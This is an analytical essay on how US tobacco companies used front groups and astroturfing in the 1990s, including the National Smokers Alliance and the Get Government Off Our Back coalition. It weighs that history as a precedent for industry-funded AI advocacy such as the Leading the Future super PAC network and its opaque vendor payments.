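# Tobacco Front Groups and Astroturfing as a Precedent for Industry-Funded AI Advocacy

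## Front groups, astroturfing and how the tobacco cases came to light

A front group presents itself as independent while a sponsor funds and steers it, and it hides or plays down the sponsor's role. Astroturfing means simulating spontaneous public support for a position that a sponsor is organising and paying for. US tobacco companies did both in the 1990s. The best-known case is the National Smokers Alliance, which the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller created for Philip Morris in 1993, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Astroturfing*. Outsiders know how such groups worked mainly because a leak and a set of lawsuits later exposed the companies' own files. Since 2025, AI companies, their executives and their investors have funded organisations that try to shape AI policy, including the super PAC Leading the Future. How well the tobacco history applies to these organisations depends on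 what the tobacco files prove, and on some distinctions that people miss when they talk loosely about "front groups".

Astroturfing is named after a brand of artificial grass. The term is traditionally credited to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas who in 1985 received a pile of letters attacking a plan to raise alcohol taxes. "A fellow from Texas can tell the difference between grass roots and Astroturf," Bentsen supposedly said. *Inauthentic Authenticity* (Alloing, Fournier and colleagues, 2026) retells the story without vouching for it. The paper reviews the academic literature and finds that scholars have since stretched the word to cover fake product reviews, click farms and other practices. It proposes defining astroturfing as campaigns that conceal their author's identity and overstate how far they come from the public. Whether the message is true does not matter under this definition,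 so a group that poses as a private citizen to post something accurate is still astroturfing.

Scholars also differ on how fake the supporters have to be. Tobacco Tactics, the University of Bath's website on the industry, applies the term to individuals who pretend to speak on their own initiative. The economists Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, use a wider definition, in which a firm astroturfs when it covertly subsidises a group that already agrees with it, so that the group lobbies where it would otherwise have kept quiet. Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, define it similarly, as a sponsor organising citizens who were not organised before. The wider definition is more useful, because people in an astroturf campaign may believe every word they say even though the sponsor has faked the campaign's spontaneity.

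### Organisations that look similar

Many organisations spend company money on politics without being front groups. A trade association openly represents an industry, as the Tobacco Institute did for US cigarette makers. An openly funded coalition or campaign organises supporters on behalf of a sponsor anyone can identify. In 2019 the e-cigarette maker JUUL Labs launched a website asking its customers to sign petitions and testify at hearings. Tobacco Tactics lists this under fake grassroots, partly because a public affairs firm phoned and emailed customers to recruit them, but the case is borderline because visitors to the site could easily tell whose business was at stake. The AI field has borderline cases too.

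In the United States, a 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a "social welfare" organisation that may do political work and generally does not have to name its donors. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Smith (2014), in *Disclosure in a Post-Citizens United Real World*, traces super PACs to *SpeechNow.org v. Federal Election Commission*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that let donors pool unlimited contributions for independent spending. Raw Story's *Disclosing donors hurts political attack ads, but keeping them secret hurts worse* (2013) gives an example of each: American Crossroads, a super PAC that files regular donor reports, and Crossroads GPS, a nonprofit that does not have to.

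Being a nonprofit or a super PAC does not make a group a front. A nonprofit can voluntarily publish its donors. A super PAC can file every report on time and still run advertisements under a name that doesn't show who funds it. If its donor is a nonprofit, the public learns only the nonprofit's name. Money whose original source the public cannot trace is called dark money. In an abstract posted on Election Law Blog, the political scientists Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky attribute dark money to gaps in the rules, complicated financing schemes and the delay before reports come out.

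### Four questions

Because a group's legal label does little to settle whether it is a front group, it helps to ask the same four questions about every group, whichever side of a debate it is on. Who pays, and can the public find out? Are the supporters real and unpaid? Who decides what the group says? Does the stated cause hide the sponsor's interest?

People for the West!, an American group of the early 1990s that called itself a grassroots campaign for western communities, shows how front groups work. Lyon and Maxwell report that corporate sponsors, several of them mining companies, supplied 96% of its money in 1992. Its chair was also the national director of state legislative affairs at Asarco, a mining company. The sponsors wanted to keep the General Mining Act of 1872, which let them acquire and mine public land for $5 an acre. Campaigning in the name of "western communities" made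 that interest sound more sympathetic. The group's funding, leadership and stated cause all suggest that it served its sponsors. They don't show whether its members were sincere, and a miner in Nevada could well have joined out of conviction.

Campaigns can also exaggerate real support. Lyon and Maxwell quote Davies, a public relations man, on how his firm produced letters to officials. A caller would ask a citizen to write, and if the citizen had no time, a writer standing by would compose the letter. Staff might then copy it by hand onto "little kitty cat stationery". The citizen was real and had agreed, but the official who received the letter still got a false idea of how much the citizen cared.

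### Why a sponsor hides

Lyon and Maxwell built a model in which a company can't get a weaker rule just by asking for one. An official has to decide how strictly to regulate a new factory. The harm it will do, θ, is either low (θL) or high (θH), and the official thinks the two equally likely. The official wants the strictness of the rule, p, to match the harm, so the official's payoff is −(p − θ)². Without more information, the official's best choice is the midpoint, (θL + θH)/2.

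The firm's payoff is −βp², where β reflects how badly strict rules hurt it. This payoff doesn't depend on θ, so the firm wants the weakest possible rule whether the factory is clean or filthy. It would lobby identically in both cases, so the official learns nothing from its lobbying.

An interest group's payoff, −(p − θ − δ)² − l, depends on the harm θ as well as the rule p. The group's bias is δ, which is negative if it leans the firm's way, and l is its cost of lobbying. If lobbying were free, a strongly biased group would always lobby, and the official would ignore it too. If the cost is in the right range, the group lobbies only when the harm really is low, because that is when a strict rule would hurt it most. Its lobbying is then good evidence that the harm is low, so the official relaxes the rule.

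The firm corrupts this signal by secretly covering the friendly group's costs when the harm is high and the group would not otherwise have lobbied. If the low harm is 2 and the high harm is 10, an official who can trust the signal sets a rule of 2 or 10 to match. Once the group lobbies in both cases, the official sets a rule of 6, so the harmful factory gets 6 instead of 10 and the clean one gets 6 instead of 2. The official knows that somebody is paying for some of the lobbying but cannot tell which part, and so discounts all of it.

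Officials can investigate. In the model they audit a share α of the lobbying they receive, and covert payment stops being worthwhile once

α ≥ 1 − S / [β(θH² − θL²)],

where S is the smallest sum the group would accept. So officials have to audit more when the firm has more at stake, and also when the group is so sympathetic that it needs very little money. As S approaches zero, the cost of deterring astroturf this way becomes prohibitive. Lyon and Maxwell conclude that compulsory disclosure would help, though only partly, since a firm could instead pay its opponents openly to change their lobbying (they call this the "bear hug") or clean up just enough to keep critics at home. The result leans on the assumption that the firm is indifferent to the harm itself. Where a company would share in the damage, its word ought to count for more.

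### What hidden sponsorship does to an audience

The evidence on ordinary audiences comes from experiments, mostly on election advertising. *Attacks without Consequence* (Dowling and Wichowsky, 2015) reports three in which people saw the same negative ad with only the sponsor changed. Candidates did better when their party ran the attack than when they ran it themselves, and better still when an independent group ran it.

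In *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007) directly tested the influence of corporate front groups on 204 students who favoured government action on wetlands, drug prices or litter. In the third week of the four-week study, each student read a press release from a real group that opposed this action, such as Citizens for Better Medicare. In the fourth week, each read a news story that exposed the group and one of its corporate sponsors.

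| Average score, scale of 1 to 7 | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the corporate sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release moved opinion by about a quarter of a point. Exposing the group undid most of that shift, and both the group and its sponsor lost more than they had gained. In the second week, 116 of the students had read a general warning about front groups, which gave them modest protection. After the press release, their support was 5.45, compared with 5.13 for the rest.

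I would not put much weight on the first shift. Every student read the press release, so the researchers could only compare views before and after reading it. They had also picked students for their favourable views, some of which would have drifted back towards the middle anyway. No one read the same text under the company's own name, so the experiment cannot show how much of the effect came from the argument and how much from hiding the company's role. The fall after exposure is larger and more convincing, although students who have just been asked to read a damning article pay more attention than most newspaper readers do.

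An earlier experiment by Dowling and Wichowsky, reported by Raw Story, tested whether disclosing donors weakens an attack ad. The 1,213 participants watched a real American Crossroads ad from the 2010 Missouri Senate race. A plain list of the top five donors made the ad less effective. A news article naming the donors had no apparent effect, but an article saying that the group kept its donors secret reduced the ad's effectiveness more than the list did.

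That last finding has not held up well in other experiments. *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016) tested an attack ad against a fictional state senator on 2,020 online participants, varying the closing disclaimer. The senator's rating fell by more than a point on a five-point scale whatever the disclaimer. Naming top donors weakened the attack somewhat, but the difference from an ad with no disclaimer was not statistically significant. A line stating that the group "does not disclose the identity of its donors" had essentially no effect. Lesenyie, in a policy brief on similar experiments, found that the standard small print mostly made no difference either. Disclosure seems to work when viewers can take in donors' names and sums at a glance, but even then the effect is small.

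Trust also falls when astroturfing is discovered. Lock and Seele gave people short written scenarios and found that they rated an astroturfing organisation as barely trustworthy or authentic, and less so the more common they thought the practice was. The damage may reach innocent groups, a concern Walker and Le (2022) raise in the subtitle of *Poisoning the Well: How Astroturfing Harms Trust in Advocacy Organizations*. The Lyon and Maxwell model would predict this wider damage, since the official in it ends up discounting everybody.

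### How the tobacco files became public

Public records sometimes show who funds a group but almost never who decides what it says, so for most industries outsiders have to guess. Tobacco is the exception because millions of the industry's internal documents became public. Smith and McDaniel (2016) describe how this happened in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, a commentary with the same title as the study by Ulucanlar and colleagues. In 1994 someone leaked a few thousand secret industry documents to a tobacco control researcher, and in 1998 the industry's settlement with the attorneys general of 46 US states released millions more. By 2016 the archive, held mainly at the University of California, San Francisco, contained more than 14 million documents, and researchers had drawn on it for more than 800 publications.

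Files like these can prove payment, planning and intent in the sponsor's own words from the time, including plans that would never appear in a tax return or donor report. A 1989 Philip Morris paper on second-hand smoke explains that the company would sometimes speak under its own name and sometimes as independent scientists or businessmen, and adds, "finally, we will need to speak as the smoker."

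The files are much weaker evidence of results. A memo can show that a company wanted to defeat a bill and paid for a campaign against it, but the bill may have failed for other reasons. Staff and contractors reporting to their superiors or clients also have a strong incentive to call their own campaigns a success. The files cannot settle what individual members believed, and they omit whatever people took care not to write down. The research is also skewed. Ulucanlar and colleagues caution that some of the studies they drew on go back to the 1970s and that most concern rich countries. Researchers studying AI advocacy have no comparable archive, so on the question of control they often rely on the kind of evidence that tobacco researchers had before 1994.

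### Recruiting, fabricating, fragmenting

Ulucanlar and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on the tobacco industry's fights over taxes and marketing and sorted their findings into the Policy Dystopia Model. The model is named after the story the companies told, in which every proposed rule leads to lost jobs, smuggling and an overbearing state. The companies managed coalitions in three ways to get other people to tell this story.

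*Recruiting* constituencies means winning over organisations that already exist. Tobacco growers and distributors already shared the industry's interests, and bars and restaurants could be persuaded that they did too. Other allies had no business link to cigarettes, so the companies adopted those allies' causes, such as tax fairness for trade unions or equality for minority organisations. The researchers counted more than 50 alliances with such groups. Money was the usual inducement, often paid through an intermediary such as the Labor Management Committee, which the Tobacco Institute set up in 1983 as a buffer between itself and the unions.

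*Fabricating* constituencies covers front groups and astroturfing. The researchers identified at least 15 astroturf organisations, some aimed at a single bill and others meant to last. They also count existing, legitimate organisations that agree to act as fronts, so a group with a long and honourable history can still be a front.

*Fragmenting* opponents was less common. The companies supported campaigns against domestic violence so that women's organisations would stay neutral on smoking, a tactic that closely resembles Lyon and Maxwell's "bear hug". They also tried to exhaust health advocates with a "flurry of legislative activity".

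One aim of the tobacco industry's coalitions, preemption, recurs in AI policy. Preemption is when a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. During the 1980s and 1990s, the industry used state laws to stop towns and counties from passing stronger tobacco rules. A federal AI law that displaced state AI laws would work the same way, one level of government higher.

### The argument from precedent

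The argument for treating tobacco as a precedent for AI advocacy is roughly that AI companies and their investors have a similar motive to use front groups. Tobacco companies secretly funded and directed groups that claimed to speak for citizens. They hid their role because their own statements carried little weight. They were responding to a threat to their profits, a motive that isn't specific to cigarettes. Regulation could also threaten the profits of AI companies and their investors, so outsiders should check whether they use the same methods.

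The files are strong documentary evidence of the secret payments, and the Philip Morris memo supports the account of why they were hidden. The dispute is over whether the lesson applies beyond cigarettes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) argues that it does, because the conflict comes from the company's interests and the product determines only how much harm follows when governments ignore it. The paper extends the lesson to food, alcohol, gambling, pharmaceuticals and the climate. Smith and McDaniel extend it to the fossil fuel industry and to Coca-Cola's reported funding of scientists who stressed exercise over diet. Neither set of examples includes AI, so applying the lesson there requires a further analogy.

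Gilmore and colleagues acknowledge that many people think the conflict is specific to tobacco. They call this a misconception and complain that successive British governments have kept working in partnership with food, alcohol and gambling companies. The sceptics have a stronger case about remedies than about methods, since a company can hide its sponsorship of a group whatever it sells. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty tells governments to keep the industry out of health policy because the conflict is "fundamental and irreconcilable". That is easy to accept when ordinary use of the product kills customers. Excluding AI companies would be harder to justify, because AI has large benefits as well as disputed risks and regulators need technical knowledge that the developers hold.

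Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that a company has a motive to hide its funding of an AI group. It doesn't show that any particular group is a front, since a company with that motive may still disclose its role. The argument also leaves out donors who fund AI safety campaigns without a commercial stake, and who may also find that a message is more persuasive coming from someone else. In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a group whose costs a sponsor secretly covers in every case gives the official no information, whether or not the sponsor's motive is commercial.

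## How tobacco companies built grassroots groups

By the late 1980s, local campaigns for smoke-free laws were succeeding across the United States, and Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds began to organise smokers against them. R.J. Reynolds used a network of field coordinators. *'To quarterback behind the scenes, third-party efforts'* (Fallin, Grana and Glantz, 2013) reports that the coordinators recruited members, held meetings and handed out agendas, petitions, letters to editors and a script for calling elected officials.

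The industry understood that funding smokers' groups could make them look less independent. In 1990 Brennan Dawson of the Tobacco Institute asked a reporter whether such groups wouldn't be "viewed as an arm of the tobacco industry" if the industry funded them and brought them to Washington. *National Smokers Alliance* (Stauber, 1994) quotes the remark as an example of the companies trying to keep their distance. Within a few years Philip Morris was paying for a much larger group.

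### The National Smokers Alliance

In a draft plan from July 1993, Philip Morris complained that lobbying was getting harder and that even members of Congress from tobacco states were "losing heart for defending smokers' rights". The plan led to the National Smokers Alliance (NSA). SourceWatch, an online encyclopedia of lobbying and public relations, dates the founding to around 1990 or 1991 in its introduction to Stauber's article, but the NSA gave the year as 1993, which fits the plan.

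Fallin and colleagues found that Philip Morris had the idea for the National Smokers Alliance and supplied "almost all the funding". According to Rampton and Stauber's *How Big Tobacco Helped Create "the Junkman"*, the company's public relations firm, Burson-Marsteller, spent millions of dollars of industry money on the launch. In an internal draft from 1994, a tobacco company described working with "four other tobacco industry-related companies" to develop the group. When the alliance closed, it named Philip Morris, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard as funders, alongside hundreds of small businesses and its own members (National Smokers Alliance, 2001). There is little doubt that Philip Morris paid the most, but the annual budget and the smaller sponsors' shares remain unclear.

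Burson-Marsteller supplied the leadership too. Thomas Humber, the NSA's president, was a vice president of the firm who had handled the Philip Morris account. Before that he had worked for Brown & Williamson, and in 1984 he chaired the Tobacco Institute's communications committee, according to SourceWatch's *W Thomas Humber*. Gary Auxier, who had also worked on the Philip Morris account, became the NSA's vice president. In 1994–95 the board consisted of Humber and four others: a former lobbyist from a firm Burson-Marsteller owned, a former co-chair of the Republican National Committee, a former Treasury official and a broadcasting executive.

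The firm's grassroots lobbying unit, the Advocacy Communications Team, started building the membership in 1993. The NSA bought full-page newspaper ads with a free telephone number. Callers got three free months of the newsletter, *The NSA Voice*, ten cards for recruiting others, and stickers to leave in shops and restaurants. Smokers could write on the stickers how much they had spent there. Members who signed up ten more people at $10 each could win a T-shirt. Members could also call another free number to order more cards and find out which politicians or officials to contact.

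The NSA also paid hundreds of young people, mostly unemployed students by Stauber's account, to sign up smokers in bars and bowling alleys. Eric Schippers, who ran the drive, said that 180 recruiters in Chicago had enlisted more than 40,000 members in two months. The figure is plausible, since it works out to about five members per recruiter per working day. But it mostly reflects the recruiters' effort, because signing a card for a paid stranger in a bar shows much less commitment than looking for a group to join.

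Schippers put the NSA's national membership at more than 300,000 in mid-1994, and by 2001 the group claimed over 3 million. Both figures come from the NSA itself, and the later one is hard to reconcile with its finances. If 3 million members had each paid even $10 a year, the group would have raised $30 million annually, yet it said it closed because carrying on would have required "a massive diversion of energy and resources to fundraising". Most of the 3 million presumably paid nothing or had stopped paying.

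Many members of smokers' rights groups were surely smokers with real grievances. They faced higher cigarette taxes and bans on smoking at work, and they could object to both without Philip Morris's help. Even Fallin and colleagues, who are very critical of the companies, accept that the groups had grassroots members in several places.

The NSA's members and their sponsor wanted different things. Polls suggested that 70% of adult smokers wished they could quit, and a group run by smokers would have had no reason to fear that they would. The NSA's stated mission was to "empower" smokers, but Rampton and Stauber quote an industry strategy document in which the word made executives nervous: "We don't want to 'empower' them to the point that they'll quit."

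### Who decided, and who wrote the letters

SourceWatch's *Additional Items for Discussion* reproduces an internal document from March 1994 listing Burson-Marsteller's ideas for the National Smokers Alliance (NSA). The firm suggested campaigning against Taco Bell, which had gone smoke-free, by making phone calls and running ads that steered its customers to other restaurants. It also proposed a fund through which smokers would help pay for lawsuits, a survey "with favorable results" and a week of calls to talk radio stations about the cigarette tax. It wanted more recruiting outside buildings, where a small test had brought in 6,800 members. Finally, it proposed a political action committee to go after members of Congress and advised the group to "pick some specific targets and defeat someone".

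The list doesn't show that the NSA carried out these ideas. It is better evidence of who was in charge, because Burson-Marsteller justified the plans by the number of issues "coming at the company", and the list includes nothing about what the members wanted.

The NSA's best-documented use of its members was a letter-writing campaign. In April 1994, the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed a rule on indoor air in workplaces where smoking was allowed. The NSA wrote to hundreds of thousands of smokers, warned them in capital letters that the rule would ban smoking wherever anyone worked, and urged them to write to OSHA. The agency received more than 115,000 comments. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) reports that the tobacco industry had solicited most of them.

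Many of the writers may have been sincere, but OSHA could not judge public feeling by the number of letters, because that number also reflected how much the industry had spent on mailings. The NSA wasn't responsible for all of the letters. R.J. Reynolds was using another public relations firm, Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, to organise veterans' groups against the same rule. OSHA withdrew the proposal in December 2001, eleven months after the NSA's board voted to dissolve the group.

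### How secret was the sponsor?

Health campaigners and journalists quickly connected tobacco companies to smokers' groups. *Tobacco Industry Front Groups*, published by Americans for Non-Smokers' Rights in the same month of 1993 as Philip Morris's draft plan, listed such organisations with their representatives and recent actions. In May 1994 Peter Stone wrote in the *National Journal* that the NSA "is increasingly looking like a subsidiary of Burson-Marsteller".

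Harold Burson, the firm's co-founder, told *The Australian* in the late 1990s that he opposed groups that hid their funding. He said that, to his knowledge, the firm had "never started or organised a group where the funding sponsorship was unknown", according to SourceWatch's *Harold Burson*.

For the NSA, this is true mainly of people who followed the political press. Stauber reports that the group kept the names of its corporate funders and organisers off its materials. A smoker in a Chicago bar would not have learned from the membership literature that Philip Morris was funding the group, and an official who received a letter from that smoker might not have known either.

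### Results and closure

Givel (2007) found in *Consent and counter-mobilization* that the National Smokers Alliance's efforts to weaken tobacco rules and taxes worked in only some campaigns. Fallin and colleagues judge smokers' rights groups in general to have been ineffectual, particularly against local smoke-free laws, and report that the industry phased them out in the late 1990s and early 2000s.

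The NSA was still running ads in 1998, including some attacking a tobacco control bill sponsored by Senator John McCain. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *New Ad Challenges False Tobacco Ad Campaign* (1998) announced an ad in reply and called the NSA an industry front group. The bill died in the Senate the next month. It had many other opponents, so it is hard to tell how much the NSA's ads contributed to its failure.

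Philip Morris, the NSA's main source of money, withdrew its support, and in July 1999 Humber wrote to Lorillard to ask for funding and offered to discuss "a development project, the Center for Individual Freedom". When the NSA's board voted to dissolve the group in January 2001, Humber insisted that it was neither "out of money" nor "defeated". The NSA would give some of its remaining assets to the Center for Individual Freedom, which was by then a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and could generally keep its donors private.

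### A misleading name in California

While the NSA was recruiting smokers, Philip Morris also funded a group whose name would appeal to people who disliked smoke. California's towns and counties had passed hundreds of local smoking restrictions. Lee Stitzenberger, head of the public relations firm the Dolphin Group, set up Californians for Statewide Smoking Restrictions with a reported half-million dollars from Philip Morris. The group gathered the hundreds of thousands of signatures needed to put a new state law on the ballot.

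The law would have set statewide rules, as the group's name implied, but those rules would have preempted the stronger local ones. Stauber says the group used its name to fool people into signing.

In November 1994 voters rejected the measure, Proposition 188, by more than two to one. A misleading name may persuade someone who stops for a minute to sign a petition, but it is less likely to persuade voters in a statewide campaign, when opponents have months to explain what the law would do and who is funding the effort to pass it.

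### Hiding the subject as well as the sponsor

In 1993 Philip Morris was preparing The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, a group that would cast doubt on research into second-hand smoke. Rampton and Stauber report that executives chose a different firm, APCO Associates, for the launch because of the publicity about Burson-Marsteller and the NSA. APCO's retainer was $37,500 a month plus expenses.

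APCO advised launching the coalition away from Washington and New York to "avoid cynical reporters from major media". It also planned to present tobacco alongside less awkward subjects, and the coalition went on to criticize the science on asbestos, dioxin and pesticides. If reporters asked, Philip Morris planned not to deny being a sponsor but to withhold how much it was paying.

In 1990 Tim Hyde, R.J. Reynolds's director of national field operations, had similarly proposed building "a movement" around freedom, choice and privacy. One of the company's field coordinators later explained why groups that opposed taxes were natural allies: "a tax is a tax is a tax to these guys". The company could work with them without having to defend cigarettes.

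### Get Government Off Our Back

In June 1994 R.J. Reynolds ran a newspaper advertisement showing a man in front of a pickup truck. It presented him as one of America's 45 million smokers, who was "getting fed up" and wanted the government off his back. At the time, the company faced threats from the OSHA proposal and a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) plan to regulate tobacco as a drug. That October, the firm Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin proposed a coalition called Get Government Off Our Back, which R.J. Reynolds paid for through the firm.

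The coalition relied mostly on existing organisations. Its first press release listed 11 members in North Carolina, many of them plainly connected to tobacco. By early 1995, a national list of 39 members had replaced that list, made up largely of groups that campaigned against taxes and regulation. Apollonio and Bero checked both lists for tobacco connections.

| Connection to the tobacco industry | North Carolina list, 1994 | National list, 1995 |
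|---|---|---|
| Industry was a member of the organisation | 6 | 1 |
| Industry funded the organisation | 2 | 17 |
| Organisation split off from an industry-funded group | 0 | 3 |
| No connection identified | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 11 | 39 |

Apollonio and Bero combine the first two rows of the national list and conclude that at least 18 of the 39 groups (46%) had financial support from the tobacco industry. The true number may be higher, because information about such contributions is limited. But the groups also had money from other industries, and many would have opposed new regulations without being paid. Paying them covertly was still astroturfing in Lyon and Maxwell's wider sense.

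Between 1991 and 2002, tobacco companies gave at least $5.3 million to Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market group that David Koch of Koch Industries had co-founded in 1984. The group was already inclined to oppose taxes, but the money helped determine which tax it opposed, where and when. Philip Morris, for example, gave it $400,000 to run a grassroots campaign aimed at wavering Democrats on a House committee that was considering President Clinton's health plan, which included a cigarette tax. When a colleague asked in 1999 whether the group was worth the money, a Philip Morris vice president cited several thousand calls that it had generated to Congress.

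The coalition named March 1995 "Regulatory Revolt Month" and held rallies in 12 states. The rallies gave R.J. Reynolds's lobbyists a way to approach state legislators who may not have realised they were dealing with a tobacco company. In Florida, for example, R.J. Reynolds recruited State Senator Mario Diaz-Balart to speak, with "no mention of tobacco" in the discussion. Press reports at the time said several legislators later signed the coalition's resolution against new regulations.

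The coalition concentrated on indoor smoking rules, and in Dallas a tobacco lobbyist speaking on its behalf called the FDA's plan a perfect example of excessive regulation. But it concealed R.J. Reynolds's role throughout. With money from R.J. Reynolds, one of the country's largest cigarette makers, the organisers said they were protecting small businesses, arguing that large firms often welcome rules that drive smaller competitors out of the market.

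By August 1995, people from the member organisations were signing opinion pieces that R.J. Reynolds had written. Even if the signatories agreed with the text, readers would have wrongly thought that several writers had reached the same view independently.

### Did it work?

In February 1995, the House of Representatives passed a bill to freeze new federal regulations. Its text matched the coalition's resolution almost word for word. This is the most striking evidence of influence, but Apollonio and Bero found no evidence of whether the match was deliberate. Lobbyists from regulated industries had written the antiregulatory parts of the Contract with America, the Republican programme behind the bill. Republicans had unveiled it in September 1994, about two weeks before the coalition's first press release, so the coalition could have borrowed from the politicians, or both could have drawn on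 the same drafts.

Apollonio and Bero nonetheless call R.J. Reynolds's decision to create the coalition "an unqualified success" and say that the group helped derail the OSHA and FDA rules. In their companion paper, *Industry Front Groups* (2007), they say that these accomplishments depended on the media not realising who was behind the group. But they caution that they relied on company files and press reports and did not interview the policymakers involved, which leaves the coalition's influence uncertain.

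The coalition clearly won press coverage and access to legislators, but its part in defeating the FDA and OSHA rules is much harder to establish. The FDA published its draft rule in August 1995, five months after the rallies. In 2000, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the industry that the agency lacked the authority to regulate tobacco. OSHA did not drop its proposal until almost six years after the coalition stopped appearing in R.J. Reynolds's files.

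It did hide its industry backing for far longer than the NSA. Apollonio and Bero found only one earlier publication that identified it as an industry front, an academic paper from 2002, about six years after R.J. Reynolds had lost interest. A reporter could have uncovered much of the story in 1995 by reading the first press release, which mentioned tobacco growers and distributors, and asking how a new, unknown organisation could afford rallies in 12 states and an aeroplane to trail its logo.

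## AI super PACs: donors, disclosure and election results

The backers of Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, supported it openly. According to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), it launched in August 2025 with $100 million in announced funding, and its leading supporters were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It promised to help friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians who, in its view, were holding the industry back.

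The network wants one set of national AI rules to override state laws. The industry argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage (The Next Web, 2026). Earlier in 2025, the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation with support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI, but the Senate dropped it after members of both parties objected.

### The Fairshake model

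Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC for the cryptocurrency industry that counted Andreessen Horowitz among its largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a very large fund, punishing candidates who want stricter rules, and helping allies or possible allies in either party. In 2024 Fairshake helped unseat Sherrod Brown, a senator from Ohio who was sceptical of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost a Senate primary in California.

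The two networks also share people. Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's two leaders, is a spokesman for Fairshake. The other, Zac Moffatt, heads the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* calls the firm a key player in the crypto campaign.

Brown and Porter might have lost anyway. But the method can work even if the money decided neither race, as long as other politicians believe they could lose their seats for opposing the industry.

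### Pledged, raised and spent

Press reports give very different sums for Leading the Future, mostly because they count different things. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) gives the network's spending plan, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) gives the network's own claim about its fundraising, and KERA News (2026) gives totals raised and spent.

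| What the figure counts | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Funding announced at launch | $100 million | August 2025 |
| Planned spending for 2026 | $125 million | February 2026 |
| Money the network said it and its affiliates had raised | over $140 million | April 2026 |
| Money raised by Leading the Future | over $75 million | June 2026 |
| Money spent on races | $23.5 million | June 2026 |

The $140 million is hard to check because the affiliates include a nonprofit, Build American AI, that does not have to report its donors.

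Even the federal filings have caused confusion. In a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the watchdog Campaign Legal Center (2026) listed donations of $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $50 million from their firm, $12.5 million each from Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, and $100,000 from the AI company Perplexity. These donations add up to $125.1 million, but the list appears to count $50 million twice, under the founders' names and again under their firm's. Without the duplicate, the total is $75.1 million, which fits the June figure.

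*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a study for the investigative group Bellingcat, also gives $125 million, but reports that Leading the Future had paid out only about $52 million by the autumn. The whole network had $34 million in cash left, according to *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. On those figures, Leading the Future had taken in at most $86 million.

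### From a donor to an advertisement

If Andreessen gives money to Leading the Future, the super PAC reports the gift to the FEC, and anyone can look it up. By the end of April 2026, Leading the Future had reported no election advertising of its own. It sends most of its money to two other super PACs, American Mission, which supports Republicans, and Think Big, which supports Democrats. Each had received $20 million by the autumn. These transfers are also on public record. The two groups have almost identical mission statements, and Vlasto is Think Big's treasurer.

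Before the March primary in Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for the House. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the ad called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". It did not explicitly mention AI, and came closest with a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". Viewers could trace American Mission to Leading the Future and then to Andreessen, but the ad gave them little reason to suspect that the AI industry was involved.

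American Mission's reports list Summit Ridge Media Group LLC as the recipient of its advertising money, but they don't show who made the ads or bought the airtime.

### The Delaware companies

By late April 2026, 94.4% of American Mission's spending had gone to Summit Ridge, and 96.8% of Think Big's had gone to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, gave mail centres in Nevada as their addresses and had no website. The super PACs' payments were supposedly for polling, television ads, text messages, direct mail and banking fees, but Campaign Legal Center could find no clients for either company outside the Leading the Future network.

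The complaint, filed in May, centers on a 1983 FEC opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign. Under that opinion, a committee does not have to list its vendor's subcontractors if the vendor is a separate business, negotiates at arm's length and expects to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies do not meet these conditions, so the super PACs should have named the firms that did the work.

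The FEC has enforced this duty before. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid for computerised phone calls through a media firm because the company making the calls had links to the white supremacist David Duke. His campaign later settled with the commission. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against Donald Trump's former campaign committee, partly because they thought the duty applied only when a vendor merely passed the money on. Campaign Legal Center disagrees with that reading and has challenged the dismissal in court.

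American Mission and Think Big deny wrongdoing and say they have complied with the law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). The complaint covered about $10.5 million. The Intercept found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies by late October, and the network did not respond to its request for comment. A quick ruling on the complaint was unlikely. The FEC already had a backlog of hundreds of investigations, according to a NOTUS story about a similar complaint.

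The shared registration date and the lack of other clients are good circumstantial evidence that these are not ordinary advertising agencies. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two possible motives, but both are guesses. Consultants might not want the public to know they work for opponents of AI regulation, or they might fear trouble with their own party for joining a bipartisan effort.

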